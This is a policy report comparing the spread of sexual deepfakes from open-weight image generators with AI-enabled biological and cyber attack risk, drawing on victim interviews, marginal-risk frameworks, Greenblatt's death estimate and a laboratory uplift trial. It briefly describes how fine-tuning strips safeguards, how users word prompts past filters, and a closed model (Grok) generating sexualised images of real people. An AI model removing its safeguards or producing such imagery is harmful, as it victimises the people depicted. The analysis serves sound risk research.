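# What deepfake mitigation does and does not predict for AI-enabled biological and cyber attacks

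## How open image generators moved policy from prevention to mitigation

A deepfake is an image, video or recording in which software has fabricated or altered a real person's likeness. The most common kind is sexual and is a form of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which means sexual images of a real person made or shared without their consent. Before 2022, making a convincing fake took skill with Photoshop, many photographs of the victim, or patience with unreliable software. Then new image generators could turn a typed description into a photorealistic picture, and within months anyone with a decent graphics card could run one at home.

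Efforts against sexual deepfakes have since shifted from prevention to mitigation. Prevention means stopping people from building a dangerous capability, or keeping it from those who would misuse it. Mitigation means reducing the harm once it is widely available. Some researchers took the episode as a warning about more dangerous AI, and the question is how much it predicts about systems that could help someone spread a pathogen or shut down a power grid.

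### Open weights

An AI model is a large file of numbers. Training sets these numbers, called parameters or weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model. A company with a closed model keeps the file on its own servers, and customers send requests through a website or programming interface. The company sees each request, can refuse it, and can ban the customer. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify.

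Nobody can recall a model once its weights are published. According to NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, the developer can no longer see who uses the model or cut off their access. If a hosting site later deletes the file, people who already have it can still share it by other means. Mistral AI, for instance, released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central server from which the file could be removed.

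Users can also remove an open model's safeguards. A filter that runs alongside the model is code on the user's machine, so the user can delete it. Safeguards trained into the weights are harder to remove, but fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on new data) can remove them too, which is one reason the Centre for Future Generations, in *Beyond the binary*, considers released models impossible to contain. Users also find wordings that get past the filters on closed models, but the owners of those models can patch them.

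### From DALL-E 2 to nudify services

OpenAI began previewing its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022 with a small group of trusted users. In May, it began adding up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022). OpenAI also took other precautions, which its *DALL·E 2* page describes. It removed the most explicit images from the training data, filtered prompts and uploaded images, and monitored use with automated systems and human reviewers.

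This seems to have worked. Writing later that year, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew found Reddit users who had tried to generate pornography with DALL-E 2 and had often been banned for it. Other researchers have since got the model to produce some sexual images, but Kamachee, Casper and colleagues write in *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) that they know of no evidence that anyone used it to make NCII of specific people at scale.

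Stability AI, a London startup, announced on August 10 that it was giving about 1,000 researchers access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, ActuIA reported. Someone leaked the model's weights a few days before the planned public release, and the company released them publicly on August 22. In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) wrote that the difference from DALL-E was that "they released the whole thing".

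Stable Diffusion's safeguards were mainly a licence and a filter. In *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, Stability AI made users responsible for using the model ethically and legally, and told them they could readily adjust the filter. They could also switch it off. The model needed 6.9 gigabytes of video memory, which a gaming PC could provide. Its training data, a huge collection of images from the web, included pornography and child sexual abuse material.

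At first, people who used Stable Diffusion to make NCII mostly targeted celebrities. DreamBooth, a technique that came out in September 2022, widened the pool of victims. A user fine-tunes the model on three to five photographs of one person until it links a label to that person's appearance. Any prompt that includes the label then puts the person in the scene it describes. A school yearbook or a social media account has enough photographs. Hobbyists then shared variants trained on pornography and interfaces that required no programming. Others built "nudify" services on top of these, where a customer with no technical knowledge can get a fake nude of a real person within minutes.

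Kamachee and colleagues cite figures on what followed. Graphika, a firm that analyses online networks, counted over 24 million unique visitors to 34 providers of synthetic NCII in September 2023. The CyberTipline, the main US hotline for child sexual exploitation, received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024, although the count includes material such as grooming guides as well as images.

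People can also make sexualised images of real people with closed models. In late December 2025, users did this by editing photographs with Grok, a closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Kamachee and colleagues note that at the peak Grok produced 7,751 sexualised images in an hour. After a backlash, X, the social network where this happened, restricted some of this use. Stability AI could not have done the same in 2022 for copies of its model that people had already downloaded.

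### What the response became

Once Stable Diffusion's weights were public, people who wanted to reduce the harm turned mainly to restricting how models and images were shared. Reddit banned several forums for AI-generated pornography. Civitai, the leading site for sharing sexual variants of image models, banned models built to reproduce real people in May 2025, after new regulation and pressure from payment firms. Users promptly archived more than 5,000 of those models and put them on Hugging Face, a more general host. Several US states made it a crime to disclose deepfake intimate images, and the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act targets the images once someone has distributed them. Some measures still targeted the models themselves. Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for its next version, and people used that version far less for sexual content, but the first version remained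 in circulation. Arkansas now lets its attorney general sue developers who lack reasonable safeguards.

"Policy of prevention" is a slightly generous name for what existed in the spring of 2022, which was one company's rules for its own product. Casper and colleagues observe that Stability AI never had to agree to those rules.

### Where a measure can act

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts such measures by where they act on the path from an AI system to the damage it causes. The path has five steps, and each measure acts just before the step it is meant to stop or reduce. The paper's worked examples are election manipulation, cyberattacks on infrastructure and loss of control to AI decision-makers, but the scheme also fits sexual deepfakes without much trouble.

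| Step | In the deepfake case | A measure that acts just before it |
|---|---|---|
| Development: someone builds the capability | A company trains an image generator | Filtering the training data |
| Diffusion: users get access to it | People download the weights | Keeping the weights closed |
| Use: someone uses it in a way that could cause harm | A pupil makes a fake nude of a classmate | Avoidance: payment firms refuse to serve nudify sites |
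| Initial harm: the first harmful event | The picture reaches other pupils | Defence: a platform detects the picture and blocks the upload |
| Impact: the damage that follows | Harassment, distress, a lost job | Remedy: a court orders sites to remove and de-link the picture |

Measures at the first two steps change which capabilities exist and who has them, while measures at the last three take both as given. Bernardi and colleagues call the last three adaptation. Mitigation means the same thing here, although climate policy uses the word for cutting emissions, which is a form of prevention. Avoidance makes misuse harder or costlier, defence stops misuse from causing the first harm, and remedy limits the damage after that.

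Criminal punishment belongs mostly under avoidance, even though it comes after the harm, because its main use is to deter people. Where to place the initial harm is partly a choice. Bernardi and colleagues define it roughly as an event that, by default, leaves someone worse off or violates a right. One could well argue that making the picture already violates a right, regardless of who sees it, in which case blocking the upload is a remedy rather than a defence.

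The same scheme covers an attack on a power grid. Avoidance might mean better detection of intruders, defence might mean AI tools that find and patch software flaws before attackers exploit them, and remedy might mean backup power for hospitals.

Bernardi and colleagues want more work on these later steps because they expect the earlier ones to become less effective. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, according to an estimate they cite, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 took. As the number of developers grows, it becomes more likely that one will release a model with no safeguards, and a government that wanted to prevent this would have to supervise ever smaller actors. Restrictions also limit legitimate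 uses, since a model without knowledge of virology is less useful to medical students as well as to terrorists.

### The slippery slope argument

When Stable Diffusion was only a few months old, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew compared image generators with more dangerous AI in *The Slippery Slope from DALLE-2 to Deepfake Anarchy* (2022). Their essay traces the technology from an originator (OpenAI) to a copycatter (Stability AI) to distributors, such as social media sites, that carry the results. They argue that OpenAI guarded its own model well, but also showed that such a model was possible and published many details of the method, which allowed others to fund and build a version without the safeguards. OpenAI's long report on the model's risks barely mentioned copies. On this view, a capability is only as restricted as its least restricted copy, and a freely downloadable model followed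 OpenAI's guarded one in less than five months. They saw no reason for the pattern to be limited to image generators.

They wanted more prevention. Originators are few and rich, and their work is much harder than copying, so they make a natural target for regulators. They also wanted researchers to do less work on risky capabilities, because just knowing that something is possible makes a copy easier to fund. Casper's position has since shifted somewhat. His 2025 paper with Kamachee treats powerful open-weight models as probably inevitable and looks for ways to reduce the harm without prohibiting them.

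The claim about copying is weaker than the claim about release. According to Casper and colleagues, Stability AI confirmed that DALL-E 2 was a principal source of inspiration. But Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* named researchers at Runway and LMU Munich as the project's leaders, and they were building on their own earlier work on latent diffusion models. That line of research would have existed even if OpenAI had published nothing, though funding might have come more slowly.

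One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the longer version of the essay appeared, complained that it never quantified the harm. The reader guessed at a hundred victims a year, which they considered sad but small beside the risk of human extinction. The authors cited a 2019 study that had found about 15,000 deepfakes online before the tools improved, though it counted deepfakes rather than victims. The same reader thought that someone else would build an image generator if OpenAI held back, and that stopping the spread of image models would mean an unjustified intrusion on the open internet. The authors replied that they were not asking for bans, and that even if such generators were inevitable, they need not have come so soon, since a delay gives regulation and safety work a chance to keep up.

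The essay had also dismissed the benefits of image generators as little more than entertainment. One commenter wrote that the same reasoning could have led someone in the 1910s to reject film because it might carry propaganda. Another noted that people use cameras for voyeurism, but society does not regulate cameras to prevent it. A third preferred the example of gene editing, where society allows the technology and regulates its applications, and pointed out that legislators could criminalise deepfake pornography. The essay did not oppose regulating use, but it expressed doubt that anyone yet had the technical means to enforce such rules, and argued for delaying more powerful successors until someone did.

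The advice to regulate use has held up fairly well for deepfakes, since legislatures later did roughly that. But it relies on society being able to tolerate the misuse that happens before authorities catch anyone, which is a much larger assumption to make about a pathogen.

In a later forum discussion, *Where are all the deepfakes*, one participant read the evidence in nearly the opposite way. They had expected that once enough people had the technology, some would use it with bad consequences. They saw surprisingly few deepfakes go viral and wondered whether the same expectation was wrong for catastrophic risks. Virality is a poor measure of the harm from sexual deepfakes, which can wreck someone's life without spreading beyond a single school. But the participant's doubt is fair, because we cannot tell from access alone how many people will attempt to cause harm or how many will succeed.

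### When a lesson transfers

In this report, an AI capability is weapons-grade if it could materially help someone cause mass casualties or disable critical infrastructure. Advice about advanced AI in general is already shifting from prevention toward mitigation, as deepfake policy did. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 found that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace, and that societal resilience, including stronger critical infrastructure, has a critical role.

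A lesson from deepfakes transfers to biology or cybersecurity when the mechanism behind it is also present there. Testing whether the deepfake experience supports that advice therefore requires identifying the mechanism behind each lesson and looking for it in those fields, rather than relying on a resemblance between the cases.

The lesson that release is irreversible also applies to a model with dangerous biological knowledge, because its weights, like those of Stable Diffusion, are files that people can copy perfectly and at almost no cost.

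Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards and takedowns reduce deepfake abuse even though a determined person can get round them. They draw a comparison with digital piracy, where one study found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%. These measures add friction, meaning extra effort, skill or expense that deters some misusers without stopping all of them. Friction helps a lot against deepfakes because many perpetrators are minors with little skill, and each one who gives up spares a potential victim. This lesson is harder to apply to mass-casualty attacks. The people who want to carry them out may be fewer and more determined, and if friction deters nine of them, the tenth can still kill a great many people.

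## Whether deepfake harms are bounded, individual and recoverable

It is only partly true that a deepfake hurts one person, that the damage has a limit, and that the victim eventually recovers. These are also separate properties, and a harm can have one without the others. People who contrast deepfakes with pandemics or long blackouts usually assume all three without distinguishing them. If all three held, a society could let the tools circulate and deal with misuse as it occurs, which would be reckless with a contagious pathogen.

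Size is how much damage a single event can do. Correlation is how much losses share a cause and so happen together. Reversibility is whether anyone can undo the damage. Frequency is whether incidents happen often enough for people to learn which defences work.

A hazard can be mild in one respect and severe in another. Road deaths are irreversible, but each crash harms few people, most crashes are unrelated, and crashes are common enough that people could learn what reduces them. Bernardi and colleagues cite British pedestrian casualties as a risk that society adapted to, partly through speed limits and safety campaigns.

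### What victims describe

*There is nothing fake about the harm* (Flynn, Eaton and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 15 Australian adults who had experienced sexual deepfake abuse and 10 who had committed it. The victims described anxiety, depression and shame. One drank heavily, and others withdrew from social life or stopped posting photographs. One received threats to kill her mother. Another found fake sexual images of herself on an OnlyFans page. One of her managers followed the page and assumed it was her side job.

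Much of this matches earlier research on image-based sexual abuse, the wider category that includes leaked genuine photographs. The new finding was that a deepfake victim has to persuade the police, an employer or her own family that the person in the picture isn't her. One woman's abuser sent her the images and told her that nobody else would know the difference. Interviews with 15 people can establish that such harms occur, but not how common they are or how long they usually last.

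Nobody can reliably remove the images from circulation either. Duffy (2026) reports in *This teen was targeted by deepfake nudes* that Elliston Berry was 14 when a classmate made and shared a fake nude of her, and that removing the images from social media took nine months. Even after removal, a victim can't know who saved a copy. One woman Flynn and colleagues interviewed worried that an employer might find the image in 20 years.

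Offenders now also use AI tools to make new images of children whose abusers photographed them, according to *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025). They can do this even after the child has been taken away from the abuser and the known images have been added to a detection database. Researchers don't yet know whether the trauma this causes differs from the trauma caused by older abuse images.

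The worst irreversible outcome is suicide, and the evidence on it mostly concerns sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish a person's intimate images unless they pay. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children has documented the suicides of at least three dozen American boys after sextortion since 2021, according to Scripps News' *As teen sextortion surges, US tech companies' choices make abuse harder*. In New Zealand, an 18-year-old killed himself within hours of a demand for $5,000. Police considered the blackmail "the predominant contributing factor", according to the Otago Daily Times' *Online blackmail warning after teen's death*.

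The images in the New Zealand case were real, and NCMEC's count covers sextortion in general, so neither is evidence that deepfakes have caused suicides. But sextortion works because the victim fears that others will see the picture and believe it, and a convincing fake can produce the same fear. Blackmailers have threatened British victims with manipulated images, according to Digital Trends' *420 UK children reported explicit deepfakes of themselves in six months*.

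"Recoverable" is therefore a poor description of the harm to many victims, though it fits the society around them better. After a deepfake spreads through a school, the school still opens the next morning, and the police and doctors who might help the victim are still at work. A large enough disaster can disable the police and doctors too. This difference comes from the size of the event rather than from whether each victim recovers.

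The harm from a single deepfake image is bounded in that it usually affects one person and those close to them, but the total harm is not. *Traces of Abuse* (2026) cites a survey of 16,000 people in which 22.6% had experienced some form of image-based sexual abuse, including forms that involve no AI.

### Harms that reach beyond the victim

Some deepfake harms are larger, or hit many people together. In early 2024, fraudsters used a video call with deepfaked colleagues to get an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong to transfer about $25 million, a large loss that fell on one company. Harms are correlated when many abusers rely on the same product. The surge of sexualised images from Grok, for example, came from many people using one feature. The harm therefore arrived all at once, but the company could also reduce it by changing that feature.

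Doubt about genuine recordings is harder to describe as an individual harm. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a real recording can claim that it is fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the "liar's dividend". It doesn't require a fake of any particular person, and it can make every recording less credible at once.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians can gain support by falsely dismissing real scandals as misinformation or deepfakes. In five experiments, they presented more than 15,000 American adults with real scandals followed by invented dismissals of this kind. When participants read about the scandal, the false claims raised support for the politician more than an apology or silence did. They mostly failed when the scandal was shown on video, though in one study blaming political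 opponents helped. The claims didn't generally reduce trust in the media.

These results are reassuring about video, but the experiments predate today's video generators. A disputed recording can also have consequences well beyond the person in it. In an example from the same paper, an allegation that a video of Gabon's president was a deepfake helped prompt an unsuccessful coup.

A case from Sudan gives the optimistic reading some support, though the commenters' reasons are less reassuring than their conclusion. In July 2023, the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that a genuine leaked recording of him was AI-generated. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, classified 105 of the most-liked replies to his statement and found that 91.4% distrusted it, while 1.9% believed him. Many commenters relied on Ardol's reputation. Others argued that AI couldn't yet imitate several people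 talking over one another, an argument that weakens as voice tools improve.

Mohamed also looked at a recording of Sudan's army chief that was AI-generated. Most commenters distrusted that too, but only about a tenth of the reasons they gave concerned AI. They were mostly judging whether the source and the story suited their politics. The most-liked comments on a few posts aren't a representative sample of Sudanese opinion, so the percentages shouldn't be given much weight. But the comments suggest that people can reach the right answer without being able to detect a fake.

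More recent cases are mixed. WITNESS's *It’s getting harder, but not impossible, to film, verify, and preserve* (2026) reports that bystanders' videos of federal immigration agents in Minneapolis early in 2026 contradicted official accounts and forced institutions to respond. After agents killed a resident, Alex Pretti, people circulated an AI-enhanced picture based on real footage, and others used it to discredit the real evidence. *“That's AI” (It Isn’t)* describes how some people also dismissed a genuine video of an earlier confrontation between Pretti and the agents as AI. The BBC's verification unit, a spokesperson for Pretti's family and a second eyewitness video had all supported its authenticity.

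In March 2026, social media users took an apparent sixth finger in a video of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, as proof that he was dead. Fact-checkers explained that the extra finger was an optical illusion. Grok then labelled the footage AI-generated in replies to users, and when Netanyahu's team released more videos, users disbelieved those too (Chowdhury, 2026, *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*).

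Courts face the same problem, even though they have more time and expertise than social media users. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that Tesla's lawyers objected to the use of Elon Musk's past remarks about self-driving cars, arguing that the recordings could be deepfakes. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) argues that such a claim can help a defendant at the International Criminal Court even if the judges reject it. This is presumably because the other side must spend time and money answering it.

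The harm from most sexual deepfakes is individual, but the damage that the liar's dividend does to evidence is shared. No court order can repair that damage the way a takedown removes a picture. Its size is very uncertain, but on the evidence so far, it looks more like a gradual increase in the difficulty of establishing facts than a collapse of trust.

### What a quiet record can tell us

Sexual deepfakes are common enough to study. Report Remove, a British service that helps children get intimate images taken down, received 420 reports of manipulated or fabricated images in the first half of 2026, against 397 in all of 2025, according to Digital Trends. One reason is that making a fake takes little commitment. Some perpetrators told Flynn and colleagues that they had been joking or playing around with an app, and one had found his tool on Google.

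The data on sexual deepfakes are messy. Flynn and colleagues cite one survey in which 6% of Americans aged 13 to 20 said they had been victims, and another in which 36.3% of 13-to-17-year-olds said someone had used AI to make sexual images of them. The surveys used different methods, so the gap between them isn't evidence of a trend. Reports also increase when more victims learn where to report. Still, with thousands of incidents, researchers can compare products, countries and years, and notice fairly quickly if a defence isn't working.

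Two invented hazards illustrate how much this matters, though their numbers don't estimate any real risk. Hazard A consists of 100,000 attempts a year, half of which succeed, and each success causes 1 unit of harm. Hazard B consists of one attempt a year with a 0.5% chance of success, and a success causes 10 million units of harm. Both cause an average of 50,000 units of harm a year.

Suppose a new defence cuts the success rate in A from 50% to 49%, which means 1,000 fewer successes in an average year. If the attempts are independent, chance typically moves the yearly total by only about 160, so one year of data would reveal the change. Correlation would make the change harder to detect, since a single new app could raise the success rate of every attempt and hide the benefit of the defence.

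In B, the probability of twenty years without a successful attack is 0.995^20, or about 90%. If the defence were half as good, the yearly chance of success would be 1% and the average loss would double to 100,000, but the probability of twenty years without a success would still be about 82%. Someone who began by thinking the two defences equally likely would, after twenty such years, be about 52.5% confident in the better one. It would take more than 450 years without a success to reach odds of ten to one.

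A government trying to prevent rare disasters can't wait for them to happen to find out whether its policy works. It can still learn from the failed attempts it discovers, particularly from how far each attacker got. It can also run exercises and test parts of the defence separately. These methods depend on knowing in advance which steps matter, whereas defenders against frequent, smaller harms can often find that out by counting cases.

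### Where cyber and biological attacks fall

| Property | Sexual deepfakes | Cyberattacks | Biological attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of one event | Usually one victim and the people close to them | From one organisation to a large part of a country's infrastructure | Often few victims if the disease isn't contagious, possibly millions if it is |
| Correlation | Low between most victims, higher when abusers share a product | High when many organisations run the same vulnerable software | Very high when infection spreads from person to person |
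| Reversibility | Copies and distress can last for years | People can restore most systems, but not lives or the secrecy of stolen data | Treatment saves some patients, but deaths are permanent and the pathogen may keep circulating |
| Frequency | Many reports every year | Constant for small attacks, rare for catastrophic ones | Very rare |

Cyberattacks fall at different points on this scale. Criminals attack businesses every day, and defenders learn from those attacks much as they would from Hazard A. An attack that shuts down infrastructure across a country is closer to Hazard B. Attackers may use the same methods for both, so experience with everyday attacks gives defenders some preparation for the rare national one.

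Software also links the risks of different organizations in ways that no individual victim can see. In 2017, Russian military hackers hid malware called NotPetya in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. The malware spread to companies around the world, and the US government put the damage at about $10 billion. Most of the victims had no part in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, but they had vulnerable machines and were connected to Ukraine, either directly or through someone else's network there.

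In biology, the important distinction is whether an agent spreads from person to person. Someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, and five people died. Anthrax rarely passes between people, so the number of victims depended on how much the attacker prepared and where it was sent. People infected with a contagious pathogen can pass it on, so the number of deaths isn't tied to the attacker's effort in the same way. Hospitals in many places may also fill up in the same weeks, which makes each case harder to treat.

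The contrast between deepfakes and biological or cyber attacks therefore holds only in part. Both a deepfake and a pandemic can permanently harm a person, so reversibility alone doesn't distinguish them. The size of the harm and its correlation across victims do, at least for contagious diseases and attacks on widely shared software. Rarity makes the difference worse, because society has the fewest chances to learn from the events that could do the most damage.

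### The value of waiting

Irreversibility also affects when to make a decision. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed the choice between preserving land and developing it. Development is permanent, but the owner of preserved land can still develop it later. If the owner will learn more about the land's value in the meantime, preserving it has an extra benefit, which economists call option value, because the owner can use what they learn to decide whether to develop it.

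A made-up example shows the size of the effect. Suppose a company could release an AI model's weights today. The model has a 90% chance of being harmless, in which case release brings a benefit of 10, and a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case release does damage of 60. The expected value of releasing it now is 9 minus 6, or 3, so release looks worthwhile. Now suppose that a year of testing would show whether the model is dangerous, and that the delay would reduce the benefit from 10 to 9. If the company waits and releases the model only if it is harmless, the expected value is 90% of 9, or 8.1.

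The argument depends on two conditions. First, the company must be unable to undo a release, which is true of open weights. If it could withdraw the model as soon as trouble appeared, it could learn by releasing the model. Second, the company must learn something by waiting. If it learned nothing from the year of testing, it would face the same choice a year later with a smaller benefit, and the value of waiting would fall to 2.1.

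This second condition is hard to meet for rare catastrophes. We learn almost nothing about Hazard B from another year without one, so "wait and see" is a bad policy if it only means watching the news. Delay helps if people use it to test the model or build defences.

### What precaution costs

Richard Posner, then a US federal judge, argued in *Catastrophe* (2004) that people neglect disasters they have never experienced, and that governments should weigh the costs and benefits of preventing them anyway. One example was the fear that a particle accelerator could create a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. If the chance is one in ten million a year and we count human extinction as a $600 trillion loss, the expected cost is $60 million a year, which is large enough to affect whether the experiments are worth running.

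Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, defends limited versions of both arguments. He thinks regulators should be willing to pay something to keep their options open when a harm is irreversible. He would also sometimes let them focus on the worst case when a harm would be catastrophic and nobody can estimate its probability.

But Sunstein is also a leading critic of the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act against a possible harm without waiting for proof. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he objects that a strong version of the principle would forbid every option, because precautions create risks of their own. Keeping a capable biology model closed might slow work on a vaccine, for instance, and any resulting deaths would be as irreversible as deaths from an attack. Releasing the model later would not recover the research missed in the meantime.

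A related worry is that the reasoning can justify anything. If we cut the chance of success in Hazard B from one in 200 to one in 20,000 and raise the damage to 1 billion units, the average damage is still 50,000 units a year. Someone who wants to ban a technology can always imagine a less likely but bigger disaster, and no number of years without one will refute them.

The objection is a good one when a large number is the whole argument. It has less force when someone can describe how the disaster would happen, and when the proposed precaution imposes little burden. Evidence far too weak to justify banning open-weight models might still be enough for a government to reasonably require suppliers of synthetic DNA to check what customers are ordering.

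### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has tried to quantify the danger from open-weight models with strong biological capability. He wrote after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and said it couldn't rule out that the model could significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Greenblatt asked what would happen if developers released the weights of models with this ability.

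His answer was about 100,000 deaths a year, averaged over many possible years, most of which would see no such disaster. He was comparing a world with these open models to one in which only closed models have the capability and their safeguards work well. If those safeguards are poor, open release adds fewer deaths than he estimated.

Most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic. Greenblatt estimated that COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, and guessed that the open models would raise the chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1% a year. An increase of exactly 0.1% would give 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 from pandemics of that size alone would require an increase of about 0.33%. Deadlier pandemics could also make up the difference, and he says that the distribution of harm is heavy-tailed, meaning that rare extreme events account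 for much of the average.

Greenblatt called the estimate quite uncertain. It depends heavily on how many people with at least slight competence want to carry out a biological attack. That number could rise if an early attack drew a lot of attention and inspired imitators, as has happened with mass shootings in the United States. The estimate also assumes today's defences. He thought that much better screening of DNA orders could reduce the risk, and that far more advanced biodefence might eventually remove it.

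At $1 million to $10 million per life, the deaths would cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubted that the ordinary benefits of open release were that large. Yet he concluded that people mainly worried about AI takeover shouldn't campaign against releasing such models, because open weights help researchers outside AI companies work on safety and make the public more aware of what AI can do. He wouldn't campaign for release either. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and estimated expected deaths from takeover and other sources at perhaps 20% of humanity.

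With these figures, even a tiny effect can change the result. Twenty percent of 8 billion people is 1.6 billion deaths. If open weights reduced that number by one part in 16,000, they would offset a year of the deaths he estimated. Nobody can measure an effect that small or even be sure of its direction, since open models may also speed up the development of dangerous AI. Greenblatt expected to oppose open release once models could substantially accelerate AI research or copy themselves and survive without human help.

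One commenter thought the estimate of the research benefit was too high, because safety researchers had barely used the largest open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and mostly used much smaller ones. If so, developers could keep releasing small models, which acquire dangerous biological abilities later, and could more easily leave biology out of those models' training data. The reply was that researchers did use a fairly large model, with 70 billion parameters, and would probably move to bigger ones as the tools improved.

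One commenter asked where the 0.1% came from and thought it was too low. Another pointed out that the security writer Bruce Schneier once ran a contest for ideas about how terrorists could do great damage with few resources. People suggested plenty that needed no biological weapon, but real terrorists don't seem to try to maximise damage in this way. Greenblatt agreed that the shortage of such people reduced the risk substantially. But he thought it was hard to be confident that nobody even slightly competent would try, and a few such attempts would be enough to produce the low probabilities in his estimate.

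## What stands between a model's output and the harm

Greenblatt's estimate depends heavily on how many people would attempt a biological attack, and also on how much work they would have left after a model had answered their questions. Someone making a sexual deepfake has very little work left. Once an image generator has produced a fake nude of a classmate, the user only has to send it to someone, or to the victim as blackmail.

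Someone who gets attack code from a model is further from causing harm than someone who gets a deepfake. They need a target they can reach over a network and that has the flaw the code exploits. They then have to run the code before anyone stops them, get from the first machine to the ones that matter, and do damage there. The target may already have fixed the flaw, or its staff may spot the intruder and disconnect the machine.

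A would-be biological attacker has the most left to do. They have to get materials and equipment, do laboratory work by hand, and release the result in a way that makes people ill. Any of these steps can fail, and some involve dealing with other people, who may become suspicious.

| | Sexual deepfake | Network intrusion | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model produces | The harmful image | Code or advice, or the attack itself if the model can operate a computer | Advice or a design |
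| What is left to do | Share the image | Reach a vulnerable target, avoid detection, cause damage | Get materials and equipment, do the laboratory work, release the agent |
| Cost of trying again | Seconds | Often minutes or hours, though each try may alert the target | Often weeks, and more materials |
| Who might interrupt | Platforms and app providers | The target's security staff, software and network firms | Suppliers, colleagues, police |

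Extra steps quickly reduce an attacker's chance of success. If an attack has five steps and the attacker has a 50% chance of completing each one, the chance of completing all five is 0.5^5, or about 3%. If an AI system makes one step certain to succeed, the overall chance only doubles, to about 6%. If it raises the chance at every step to 70%, the overall chance rises more than fivefold, to about 17%. A little help with every step can therefore matter more than making one step certain. But if any step remains impossible for the attacker, help with the others makes no difference.

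Real attacks are more complicated than this, because someone good at one step is often good at the next, and attackers can sometimes retry a failed step.

### What a model adds

Counting steps doesn't tell us how much AI changes the danger, since some attackers could already complete many of them without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore look at marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools, knowledge and other models already allow. Many of them were academics, though several worked at organisations that release or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face. They propose six steps for assessing any particular kind of misuse:

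1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk, including with new defences.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

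Kapoor and colleagues assessed how much risk open models add for digitally altered non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). A Telegram bot had already produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women with older techniques, but fine-tuned open models had made it much easier for people with no expertise to target a specific person, and real incidents had followed. Many of the models could run on a laptop or phone, so preventing their spread wasn't feasible, although sites could still crack down on variants made to produce NCII. The researchers concluded that open models added considerable risk and that defending against it looked hard.

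For cybersecurity, Kapoor and colleagues considered only the automated search for software flaws. Attackers had for years used "fuzzing" tools, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search with open models. They also argued that defenders could use the same models and had better access to their own systems. They rated the added risk as low, assuming that defenders would keep getting the best tools and would invest in using them. They noted that writing malware would need a separate analysis.

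For biology, Kapoor and colleagues scored a 2023 paper by Gopal and colleagues rather than doing their own analysis. Gopal and colleagues had warned that untrained people could use open models to obtain a pandemic pathogen. They made the threat clear, but didn't examine how someone might obtain a pathogen without AI or compare the model's help with what was already on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues also cited two studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for an attack.

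The 2024 verdict on biology was therefore that nobody had shown a marginal risk, which is a weaker claim than that there was none. Kapoor and colleagues scored seven studies of different kinds of misuse, and only one, on child sexual abuse material, adequately addressed all six steps.

The evidence was better for NCII partly because the harm is close to the model's output. Researchers could count the images and see which models had made them. Biological attacks are so rare that a few years without one would have given researchers almost no evidence about whether models had made an attack more likely.

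The added risk from a new open model also depends on the baseline, and a developer who wants a reassuring answer can usually find a baseline that gives one. If each new open model makes an attack 10% more likely than its predecessor did, every release looks fairly harmless compared with the last, but after ten releases the risk is 2.6 times as high. Kapoor and colleagues allow for several baselines, including a world with only closed models, so this isn't an error in their framework.

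### Beginners in a laboratory

Researchers have since filled some of the gap for biology by measuring uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task when an AI system helps them. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe their study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, as the largest public trial of this kind.

A randomized trial recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were assigned to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

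For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants spent four hours each weekday in a laboratory working on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Laboratories use this virus to deliver genes, and it isn't known to cause disease. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to choose.

The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without AI (6.6%).

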